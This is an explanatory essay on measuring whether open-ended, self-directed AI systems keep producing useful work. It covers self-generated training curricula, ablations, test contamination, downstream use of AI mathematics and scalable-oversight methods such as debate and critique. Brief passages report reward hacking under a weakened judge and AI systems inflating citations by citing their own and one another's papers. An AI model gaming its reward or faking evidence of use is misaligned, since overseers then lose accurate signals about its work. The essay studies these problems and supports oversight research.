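The team then tested the first agent in mazes that a person had designed to be difficult, with 50 attempts at each. It solved Labyrinth 40% of the time and Maze 18% of the time. An agent trained on mazes from a designer that aimed only to make it fail solved them 10% and 0% of the time, respectively. Agents trained on randomly placed walls solved neither. PAIRED was also the only method whose generated mazes kept requiring longer routes to the goal.

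*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which starts from empty rooms, makes small random changes to earlier levels, and keeps the results with high estimated regret. On held-out mazes, the middle half of ACCEL's results averaged close to a perfect score, compared with under 80% for the next best method, which only selects from random levels. On a much larger type of maze, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and the other method 25%.

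In a second experiment, a two-legged robot walked over rough ground, pits and stumps. As the run went on, a growing share of the courses ACCEL kept for training were extremely difficult. The robot solved 73% of held-out courses with rough ground but only 12% of those with stairs, which the generator in this experiment could not build. Stairs may simply be harder, but the result illustrates how a program can generate ever harder tasks and still leave out something people want.

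### XLand and AdA

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world where each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A program proposed tasks and accepted those where the agent did better than random behaviour but did not yet fully succeed. People also wrote 42 tasks that the agents never trained on, including hide and seek, capture the flag, and stopping a ball from rolling down a slope.

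The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 on the hand-written tasks. The team measured progress mainly on a separate, automatically generated test set of 11,746 tasks and scored each result relative to what a group of reference agents could achieve.

| Result on the fixed test set | After two generations of training | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent earned any reward | 91% | 95% |
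| Relative score at the 10th percentile of tasks | 23% | 82% |
| Relative score at the median task | 79% | 112% |

The remaining 5% of tasks were impossible even for people. Over the five generations, the program selected stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer ways to succeed. But the table doesn't show that these tasks caused the improvement, because the team also changed the agents' reward after the second generation. A better test replaced the selected tasks with random ones and kept everything else the same, which cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%.

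*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a later agent trained in an extended version of XLand. Its training favoured tasks from which it seemed to have most to learn. The researchers tested it on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same source and on 58 written by people, 30 for one player and 28 for two. On the single-player tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as quickly as human players did.

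The hand-written task Spacer Tool required the player to use one object to move another. People could solve it but AdA could not, and the team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Tests from the same source as the training tasks would probably not have revealed this weakness, because they would rarely include such situations. A median score across the 30 hand-written tasks would not reveal it either, so researchers need to look at individual results.

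The novelty of AdA's abilities begins to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Experiments by Bauer and colleagues support both explanations. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network.

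The learner's history also affects its performance. When the AdA team trained a fresh network and initially used the old one as its teacher, the new one did much better for the same total amount of experience. The fifth generation in XLand likewise overtook the fourth even when the fourth trained for just as long. A plateau can therefore come from the learner, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the tasks had drifted.

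### Language models that write their own problems

Language models can write problems in a much wider range of subjects than these simulators allow. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve programming exercises. In each exercise, the model has to work out a Python program, its input or its output from the other two. The computer runs the program to check the answer. The only example the team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

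The main tests were public benchmarks that people had written for other purposes. A seven-billion-parameter model already specialised for code improved its average score on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though all the training exercises were about code. Changes on individual benchmarks varied more. The general-purpose version of the model gained 7.8 points on one coding benchmark and lost 1.9 on another.

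Most of the gain came without training the model to write better exercises. The general-purpose model's overall average rose from 39.8% to 46.8% with the full method, and to 45.4% when the team trained it only to solve exercises. Access to the archive mattered more, since the average reached only 43.8% when the model wrote new exercises without first seeing examples of its earlier ones.

On tests similar to the exercises, a model with three billion parameters seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while models with seven billion and 14 billion kept improving. All three were trained with the same method, so this is another case where a plateau depended on the learner.

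### When the gains stop

R-Zero, a successor to Absolute Zero, writes mathematics questions without a program to check the answers. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes each question and another, the Solver, answers it several times. If s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward for difficulty is

min(s, 1 − s).

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. If nine out of ten agree, it is only 0.1. The Solver then trains on the questions, treating its most common answer to each as correct. To discourage repetition, a penalty lowers the Challenger's reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

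Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's test scores usually levelled off or fell after three rounds, heading back towards those of the untrained model. Meanwhile, the Challenger returned to kinds of question it had used in earlier rounds and reused the same reasoning in different settings. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell even as both kinds of repetition rose, so a team that watched only the penalty would have thought the questions were becoming more varied.

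The researchers' own system, R-Diverse, stores past questions and compares the methods needed to solve them. A second model translates each question into a short program, and an embedding model compares the programs. The table shows results for a model with four billion parameters.

| Average test score | Seven mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | 21.9% |
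| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1% | 29.8% |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7% | 31.5% |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6% | 31.4% |

The last two rounds improved scores in mathematics but not in general reasoning. More than half the gain in mathematics came from two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. Someone who cares about general reasoning could reasonably say that the new questions stopped being useful after the third round, though a mathematics teacher might disagree.

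Other studies also found early stagnation. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of invented problems stopped growing early and that standard wording-based measures did not detect this. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models that practised searching for answers to self-generated questions peaked within about 50 training steps and gained little or nothing after the second round.

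The filter on new problems can determine whether training succeeds. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that without a check on which invented problems entered the training data, training collapsed irreversibly whatever reward the researchers used. They reproduced the collapse in an artificial language with only 15 operators, so it was not specific to Python.

Stagnation is not inevitable, though. The image-reasoning models in *MM-Zero* (2026) were still improving after five rounds. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for interpreting satellite images slowed after six rounds on a fixed set of questions, then improved again when the researchers repeatedly doubled the set. This suggests that a score can level off because the system has learned what it can from its current questions. The questions came from an existing collection, so the result doesn't show that a system could invent useful new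 ones itself.

All these runs are short. Five rounds of R-Diverse total 100 training steps, 25 for the Challenger and 75 for the Solver. These runs are good evidence that self-generated problems can quickly stop helping, but they provide little evidence about a system that has chosen its own work for months.

### Testing what the latest tasks added

The most direct way to find out whether recent tasks were useful is to train without them, a type of experiment called an ablation. Suppose that a system has invented 5,000 tasks. Researchers train identical copies on different parts of the archive and give each the same held-out test, with these results:

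| Training material (invented example) | Test score |
|---|---|
| First 3,000 tasks | 66% |
| First 4,000 tasks | 71% |
| First 4,000 tasks, with extra practice on them | 71% |
| All 5,000 tasks | 71% |
| First 4,000 tasks and 1,000 new ones written by people | 75% |

This test detected no benefit from the last 1,000 self-generated tasks. The third row controls for training time, because a copy that trains on more tasks usually also trains for longer, and any gain might come from the extra time. The final row rules out the possibility that the learner could no longer improve or that the test could not register improvement, since tasks written by people raised the score from 71% to 75%.

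Copies of the system with equal test scores may still differ in ability. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and the copies trained on 4,000 and 5,000 tasks each correctly answer 25 that the other gets wrong. The margin of error on the difference in their scores is then about plus or minus 2.8 percentage points, so a small gain could go undetected. Training on the last 1,000 tasks might also have improved some useful skills while weakening others. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times to distinguish such changes from chance.

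The tasks may also become useful only later, by leading the system to better ones. To test this, researchers can make two copies of the whole system, delete the last 1,000 tasks from one copy's archive and let both continue. If the complete copy scores 76% on the human-designed tests after another 1,000 tasks and the other scores only 72%, the deleted tasks probably helped the system find better ones. If there is still no difference, the tasks might prove useful after 10,000 more, but the owner would have less reason to keep paying for similar work.

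Full ablations take a lot of compute because each copy needs its own training run. Researchers can use less by starting from the saved copy at task 4,000 and training only on the later tasks. They can also remove one niche at a time, which might show that a small part of the recent work was valuable even though the average task was not.

### What a good score can hide

A high total score may reflect work the system did long ago. If the score rose from 40% to 71% during the first 4,000 tasks and then stayed there, a report that compared only the first and last scores would still show a gain of 31 points. Training again on old questions can also keep the score high. R-Diverse fills 30% of each round's training data with earlier questions so that the model doesn't forget what it knows. A system trained this way could keep passing old tests even if its new tasks contributed nothing.

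Tests cover only what their writers thought to include. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a model writing tasks in subjects without an automatic checker tends to favour tidy, familiar ones and neglect others, such as subtle metaphors and rare logical paradoxes. If the test writers have the same preference, the scores will not reveal the gap. A system might also discover a valuable new field that none of the tests cover, and its score would not reflect the discovery.

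Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training material. A language model may have been trained on a public benchmark before its self-directed training began, or it may generate near-copies of the questions as practice. Suppose it has memorised the answers to 40% of a test, and its success rate on the rest falls from 60% to 50%. Its overall score falls from 76% to 70%, which understates the ten-point decline on the questions it hasn't memorised.

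Comparing a model with its own earlier score removes some of this problem, since both versions were pretrained on the same material. Tests newer than the model remove more of it. The 2025 AIME took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues used, and the general-purpose model's score on it rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. That is encouraging, but the test has only 30 problems, so the model went from one correct answer to four.

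A test saturates when it becomes so easy that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. The model in the R-Diverse table scored 87.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before this training, and 92.3% after three rounds and again after five. The unchanged score is weak evidence about whether the last two rounds improved the model. Replacing such tests with harder ones helps, as the larger mazes did for ACCEL, but a test that every copy fails is just as uninformative.

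Finally, a capable system can do well on people's tasks while spending its time on something else. The theorem-proving experiment by Bailey and colleagues came close to this. Without the Guide, most of the invented problems became convoluted, but the solver's results on the targets hardly changed. Held-out tests measure ability, so they can miss drift in what a system chooses to work on.

### Keeping the tests informative

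Keeping a test set private makes contamination less likely. The people who run the test still have to control access, because sending the questions to a model on its developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. A team that receives a score after every change can also gradually adapt its system to the test without seeing the questions. The team would learn less about the test if the testers reported results only once a quarter and gave broad categories instead of scores for each question.

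Renewing the questions protects against both problems, but a new set may be harder than the last. To compare versions at the same difficulty, researchers can give September's questions to saved copies of the system from March and June as well as to the current one. The older copies must run with their original tools and settings, or the comparison will also reflect any changes to them. Human ratings need anchors to be comparable over time, because researchers can't recreate the raters' frame of mind from six months ago.

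Commissioned tests are the best way to follow a system into new fields. If an archive has moved from graph theory to chemical design, chemists can write problems whose solutions would matter to them. They should write these before seeing the system's results. Otherwise they may test what it already does well, and the standard will shift with the system's work. Some experts should also write tests in the original fields, to show what the system has neglected. The sets need to be large enough to detect modest changes, which is expensive in advanced subjects, and a very new field may have no experts outside the system's own team.

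Any test loses its independence once its scores influence what the system does next. Stooke and colleagues therefore kept separate validation and test sets. They used validation scores to decide which agents to copy and how to adjust the rules for accepting training tasks, and reported results on the test set. They also excluded validation tasks whose worlds or games were too similar to those in the test set. The validation scale changed between generations as new opponents joined, so only the fixed test set allowed a fair comparison over time.

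Self-modifying coding agents are often evaluated on the same tests that guide their changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* measures progress on SWE-bench and Polyglot, two sets of programming problems, but its agents also use their test logs to rewrite themselves. Their rising scores are therefore good evidence that they improved at the work they were selected for, but weaker evidence that they would do equally well on different work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes another agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it solves software problems. Evaluators of such an agent would also have to record which version produced each answer.

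Selection alone can inflate a score. Suppose 20 versions of an agent are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level. If developers keep that version and report the same score, they will see progress that didn't happen. Retesting the version on new questions would correct this.

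Using human tasks to guide the system may still be worthwhile. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) extends R-Zero by showing the Challenger some tasks written by people and mixing them into the training data. This could keep the invented problems closer to what people want, but the human tasks used this way can no longer serve as an independent check. A developer with 1,000 expert problems might use 600 to guide the system and 300 for regular tests, and keep the last 100 sealed until an important decision, such as whether to continue the run.

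## Does anyone use what the system produces?

Tests can show that a system has become more capable, but not whether anybody wants its work. Downstream usefulness is the value an artifact has when someone outside the system uses it. For example, a mathematician might borrow the method of a proof, or a hospital might adopt a faster way to scan patients. Such use is the most direct evidence that an artifact is useful to people, but it may take decades to appear.

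### Six kinds of evidence

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. The times are typical ones.

| Evidence | What happens | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Others get the same result or check the proof | Minutes for a proof in Lean, weeks to years for an experiment |
| Citation | A later work mentions the result | Months |
| Reuse | A later work depends on the result | Weeks to decades |
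| Laboratory confirmation | A prediction holds in a physical test | Weeks to years |
| Deployment | Someone puts the result into service | Days for software, often more than ten years for a drug |
| Measured benefit | People do better than they would have with the best alternative | After deployment |

Replication shows only that a result is reliable, and a citation may be one entry in a long list of related work. Reuse is stronger evidence of relevance because the later work would be incomplete without the result.

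*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of known software flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers have exploited. Many of the newly discovered flaws may therefore matter little. But the number of exploited flaws could also be low because people found and repaired flaws before attackers used them, which would be a success.

Google uses code that AlphaEvolve produces. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program, uses language models to rewrite code and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. agifriday, in *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, says it improved some of Google's machine-learning training, including training for AlphaEvolve itself, by about 1%. If a training run cost $100 million and the cost fell in proportion, Google would save $1 million. A company can gather this kind of evidence quickly by timing its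 own software before and after a change.

Biomedical research takes longer to evaluate. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, and Google's AI Co-Scientist propose hypotheses that people can test in the laboratory, such as new uses for existing drugs. A positive result in cells is better evidence than a high rating for the proposal, because the experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. But many treatments that work in cells fail in patients, and only a clinical trial can measure how much a treatment helps patients.

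### Who chose the problem?

People choose the problems for all three systems. An engineer tells AlphaEvolve which program to improve, and a scientist gives Robin a disease or Co-Scientist a research goal. Success shows that such a system can do useful work when given a useful problem, but it provides almost no evidence about what the system would work on if it chose its own problems, which is what matters for agenda drift.

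The same is true of the largest release of AI mathematics so far. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company had posed 4,000 problems to its agents. The success rate of about 9% measures the model's ability to solve problems that OpenAI chose.

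Sometimes people and the system share the choice of what to work on. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where AI agents pick problems from a collection of tens of thousands. A system working on a problem that someone else set also makes choices, such as which lemmas to prove and which concepts to define. If mathematicians later used those lemmas and concepts in their own work, that would be some evidence that the system chose well.

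Researchers could test a system's choices more directly by asking mathematicians to rate the importance of all 4,000 problems on a list like OpenAI's, then giving the system enough computing to attempt only 100 and letting it choose which. If its choices rated no higher than random problems of similar difficulty, the test would give no evidence that it can identify what mathematicians value, even if it solved all 100. For problems that the system invents, researchers would have to record where each one came from and compare how often outsiders later use the results.

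### Counting solved problems

Mathematicians disagree about how valuable the results of 2026 are, even though most of the results answer questions that people had already asked. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been solved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

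Counterexamples, which can settle a question without explaining much, were a minority of the new results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release.

Ranking by mentions gives a better idea of importance than a simple total does, because mathematicians wrote the papers for their own purposes. Left to Solve reported 2,616 solved problems within days of its launch, but Tom's Guide points out that many came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some were already known or wrongly stated. Even a carefully edited list can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some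 had been solved years before the list was updated.

Still, mentions measure how famous a problem is. A problem may be famous because it is easy to state, and a mention may only serve to make a paper's topic sound important. The ranking also ignores the quality of the solution, so a proof that leads to a lot of new research counts the same as one that nobody can understand.

Other rankings also judge a question before anyone knows what use its answer will be. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs, considering fame, reach across fields and practical impact. OpenAI's release addressed 90 of these 500 problems, according to Leech and colleagues, though OpenAI's own models helped rank them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a smaller collection of problems, which mathematicians sort by significance.

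### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" on 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

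The proxy used to work well because a person who solved a famous problem usually had to develop new ideas and explain them to others. A company can now produce a solution without anybody learning much from it. This is another case of Goodhart's law, and *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the October release, accuses OpenAI of exploiting it. The post argues that mathematicians earn credit by solving problems, so the company tried to collect as much of that credit as it could.

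Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two criticisms of the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, so checked machine proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that.

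The count and the declaration are compatible. The count of thirty-two famous problems is strong evidence that AI can answer questions people care about, while the medallists are concerned with what people gain from the answers, which varies from one result to the next.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians checked the result and wrote it up, and that Will Sawin then sharpened it. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. This is clear evidence of unusually fast reuse.

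VietNamNet's *Nước mắt nhà toán học sau 'cơn bão' lời giải từ AI*, which draws on Guardian reporting, gives two contrasting examples from the mathematician Geordie Williamson. An AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture showed mathematicians that they had been on the wrong track and opened up new connections. An advance on Hadamard matrices a month later gave them no new ideas, though a count of results would include both.

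A solution can also have a downside. Willison (2026) quotes a warning from Terence Tao, one of the medallists, that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao adds that even a rumour of someone's work can set off a huge AI effort that settles the problem before the original project has reached its potential. A full measure of usefulness would subtract the value of the ideas that people might have developed while working on the problem themselves, but nobody can observe those ideas directly.

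### Practical use

Three days after the October results came out, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for them. He expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

One result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for much of the world's computing. The new method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in a number of steps that grows roughly as n^2.25, whereas the school method takes about n^3. But thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The reason is that such methods often have a very large fixed cost. If the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, it beats the school method only when

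n^0.75 > C, or n > C^(4/3).

If C were a trillion, the tables would need more than 10^16 rows, far more than any computer could store. The theorem could still become useful if somebody found a version with a much smaller C.

### Sleeping beauties

Long delays are common enough that researchers who study citations have a name for a paper that attracts little attention for years and then a lot. They call it a sleeping beauty. One measure of the delay, the beauty coefficient, compares the paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak. If c_t is the number of citations in year t, and the peak comes in year m, then

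B = the sum, from t = 0 to m, of [c_0 + (c_m − c_0)t/m − c_t] / max(1, c_t).

The first two terms in the square brackets give the height of the line in year t, so each year adds the gap between the line and the actual citations. Dividing by c_t gives more weight to gaps in years with few citations. Suppose a paper received one citation a year for 20 years and then 21 the next year. The gaps would be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19, so B = 190. A paper whose citations rose steadily from 1 to 21 over the same period would score 0.

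After ten years, however, the first paper would also have scored 0, since its citations had not yet risen. The coefficient can identify a sleeping beauty only after such a rise, so it can't help an auditor decide which neglected artifacts to keep.

George Boole proposed a symbolic calculus for logic in the 19th century, and it later became the backbone of computer science, according to The Indian Express. An auditor who checked for practical use after ten years would have found no sign of this later use. One famous case doesn't show how common such long delays are, but an auditor can still work out how much a lack of early use should count.

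Suppose that a share p of artifacts will eventually find a use, and that a share F of those uses begin by a certain age. If an artifact is still unused at that age, the chance that somebody will use it later is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF).

Suppose 20% of artifacts are eventually used. If only a tenth of those are first used within a year, an artifact that is still unused after a year has an 18% chance of being used later, which is almost as high as when it was produced. If nine-tenths are first used within 20 years, an artifact that is still unused by then has only a 2.4% chance. A lack of early use therefore can't prove that an artifact is irrelevant, but a long enough period without use is evidence that it is. These figures are invented, and nobody yet knows the usual delay for research that an AI system chose for itself.

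To look for drift, researchers should compare artifacts at the same age. For example, they could check January's work in July and July's work the following January. Otherwise the newest work would always look the least useful.

Even then, a shortage of readers can look like drift. Suppose outsiders can study 50 results a month and use half of what they study. If the system's output grows from 100 results a month to 200, the share in use falls from 25% to 12.5%, even if the work is as good as before. This is a realistic concern. VietNamNet quotes Jon Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, as saying he felt almost besieged by so many papers in so many fields. Researchers should therefore also record how many results outsiders studied, and calculate what share of those results the outsiders used.

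### When use misleads

Popular results are not always valuable ones. In Gangloff's study, later use helped predict which definitions mathematicians single out, but not which theorems.

Publicity can also inflate citation counts. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have used solved problems to market their models. A result backed by a large company will attract commentary, and some of the papers that cite it may be about the company or the controversy. Predicted applications also get attention, but they don't show that anyone has used a result. For example, thezvi mentions an AI-written list of possible uses for the October results, from fusion research to body scanners.

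AI systems can also create the appearance of use by citing their own papers and one another's. If a system writes 100 papers and each cites ten earlier papers from its own archive, it generates 1,000 citations without any outside readers. Citations between different companies' systems are harder to discount because they look independent. Citation counts also rise as the literature grows. *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in less than a year. If each paper cites as many others as before, the number of new citations also doubles, even if people's interest hasn't changed.

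But use by a machine can be meaningful. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The solutions drew on a paper he had written with Sabine Braun and on Hannah Alpert's extension of it. The AI applied human ideas to questions that people had asked. A citation count couldn't distinguish this use from a mention in a paper that nobody will read.

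AlphaEvolve's contribution to its own training is a less clear case. Saving computing time is a practical benefit to Google, but a system could spend years becoming more efficient at work that nobody wants. To rule this out, researchers have to trace what the savings are used for until they find a person who uses the result.

### Tracing use to a person

Compressed sensing is a good example of research that led to a clear benefit. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) explains that patients once had to lie still in an MRI scanner for up to half an hour, which was almost impossible for children without sedation. In the mid-2000s, researchers showed mathematically that a computer could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements. Manufacturers built this method into scanners, and scans became shorter. A researcher can check each step from the theorem to its effect on patients.

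A study of an open-ended system could trace its results in the same way:

1. Draw a random sample of artifacts from each period, and record whether a person or the system chose each problem.
2. At fixed ages, such as six months and two years, search for later papers, programs and products that depend on each artifact.
3. Where the user is another AI system, continue along the chain until it reaches a person or a practical outcome, or comes to an end.
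4. Ask each person what they did with the result and what they would have used without it.
5. Where possible, measure the outcome against that alternative.

Step 4 matters because a widely used result can add little. If a new method cuts a 30-minute scan to 10 minutes, but an existing method would have cut it to 12, the new method contributes a saving of two minutes, not 20. In pure mathematics, the outcome might be a new proof by a person, or a mathematician's account of what the result taught them. Without such an outcome, the study would miss most of what the Fields medallists value.

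If only 2% of artifacts are ever used, a sample of 50 will contain about one used artifact, so researchers should also ask possible users which results have helped them. This finds more successes but can't show what share of the system's work is useful, because users can't report on results they haven't heard of.

No published study seems to trace a self-directed system's work to its users in this way. AlphaEvolve's saving was measured, but on a task that people chose. The first 103 papers from FARS, which chose its own studies, would be a good place to start because a small team could trace them all.

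## What can be judged once the work exceeds its evaluators?

Ratings, audits and tests of use depend on people who can follow the work well enough to assess it. An open-ended system may eventually produce results that no available expert can assess unaided. But people may lose some kinds of judgement before others. They may still know that a result is correct when they no longer understand it, or see that it matters without knowing why it works.

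### Correct, understood, important

In mathematics, correctness is the easiest of these to preserve. Lean checks every step of a proof, however long it is, so a person needs to read only the definitions and the final statement to know what was proved. But Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is trivial or profound, and a proof can pass without anyone understanding it.

Important research does not always bring understanding. The organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools now let authors solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why people study it. Similarly, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, performs at a superhuman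 level but has not yet given people new intuitions about proteins.

People can often judge how important a result is from its statement alone if they asked the question. A doctor can value a drug without knowing how it works, and a mathematician can value the answer to an old conjecture before reading the proof. An open-ended system also invents its own questions and concepts, so an outsider may not understand even the statement of a result.

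### Breaking the judgement into parts

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most split a hard judgement into easier ones. For example, someone who can't assess a 200-page proof may be able to assess each lemma.

Evaluators can try the same approach on relevance. Suppose a system invents a new kind of graph and proves 300 theorems about it. Evaluators could ask whether any of the theorems settles a question people had already asked or shortens a known proof, and whether the new graphs occur in problems people already study. A careful search could answer much of this. But evaluators would also have to ask whether the new concept is likely to lead to anything useful, which is about as hard to answer as the original question.

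*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness. Some parts, such as how important an experiment is, will still need judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Splitting the work helps as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, and the paper leaves open how far that holds for difficult research. Small errors also accumulate. If a verdict depends on five parts and people judge each correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, they will get all five right only 59% of the time.

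### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The idea is that recognising a flaw someone else points out is easier than finding it alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) called for testing such methods on judges who start with the wrong belief, because these judges may favour whatever fits that belief.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments used 507 people and 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each person chose the statement that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose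 from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which could be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, so more than half of the 16-point gain could have come from people abandoning their beliefs at random. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people being right after the debate, which isn't enough to show that they did better than guessing. The group with one adviser started above 50%, so it had less to gain. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

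*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a simpler arrangement, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The table compares this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. The judge's score averages its performance on correct solutions and on incorrect ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks each solves alone | Change in judge's score, points |
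|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs of proposer and judge. The gap in ability between proposer and judge did not determine which pairs benefited. On the programming tasks, the third pair gained 14 points with a gap of 8.5, while the last gained nothing with a gap of 13.2. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

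Extra rounds of debate may matter more when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a deliberately weakened judge stayed more reliable during training when the first model could respond to the critic. Preliminary experiments with a standard judge showed no such advantage.

All three studies scored the judges against known answers, so they tested judgments of correctness, not importance. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their result extends to work without an automatic check. There is reason to doubt that it does. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can run the program on that input. If a critic claims that nobody will ever need a theorem, the judge can only decide whether to believe the critic.

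Some objections to a result's relevance are easier to check than others. A critic might claim that a theorem is a special case of one from 1987, that an existing method is faster, or that an algorithm needs more memory than any computer has. Evaluators could ask critics to make only claims of this kind. Critics would then be better at exposing worthless work than at recognising valuable work, because evidence of future value is rarely available to check.

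Advisers can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements step by step and present the outcome to a judge. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but reduced those of stronger judges by 2.8% and 3.7%. In judgments of relevance, agreement between the advisers would also carry a risk, because two similar models may both rate a topic as fascinating when people would not.

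Another approach is to train a model to explain itself to a weaker reader. Elasky and colleagues describe prover–verifier games, a 2024 method that repeatedly trains a model to write solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. This aims to make the reasoning easier to follow, which would also help people who want to know what a system is working on. But even a trivial theorem can have a clear proof, and a system rewarded for clarity when choosing its tasks might avoid deep problems in favour of ones that are easy to explain.

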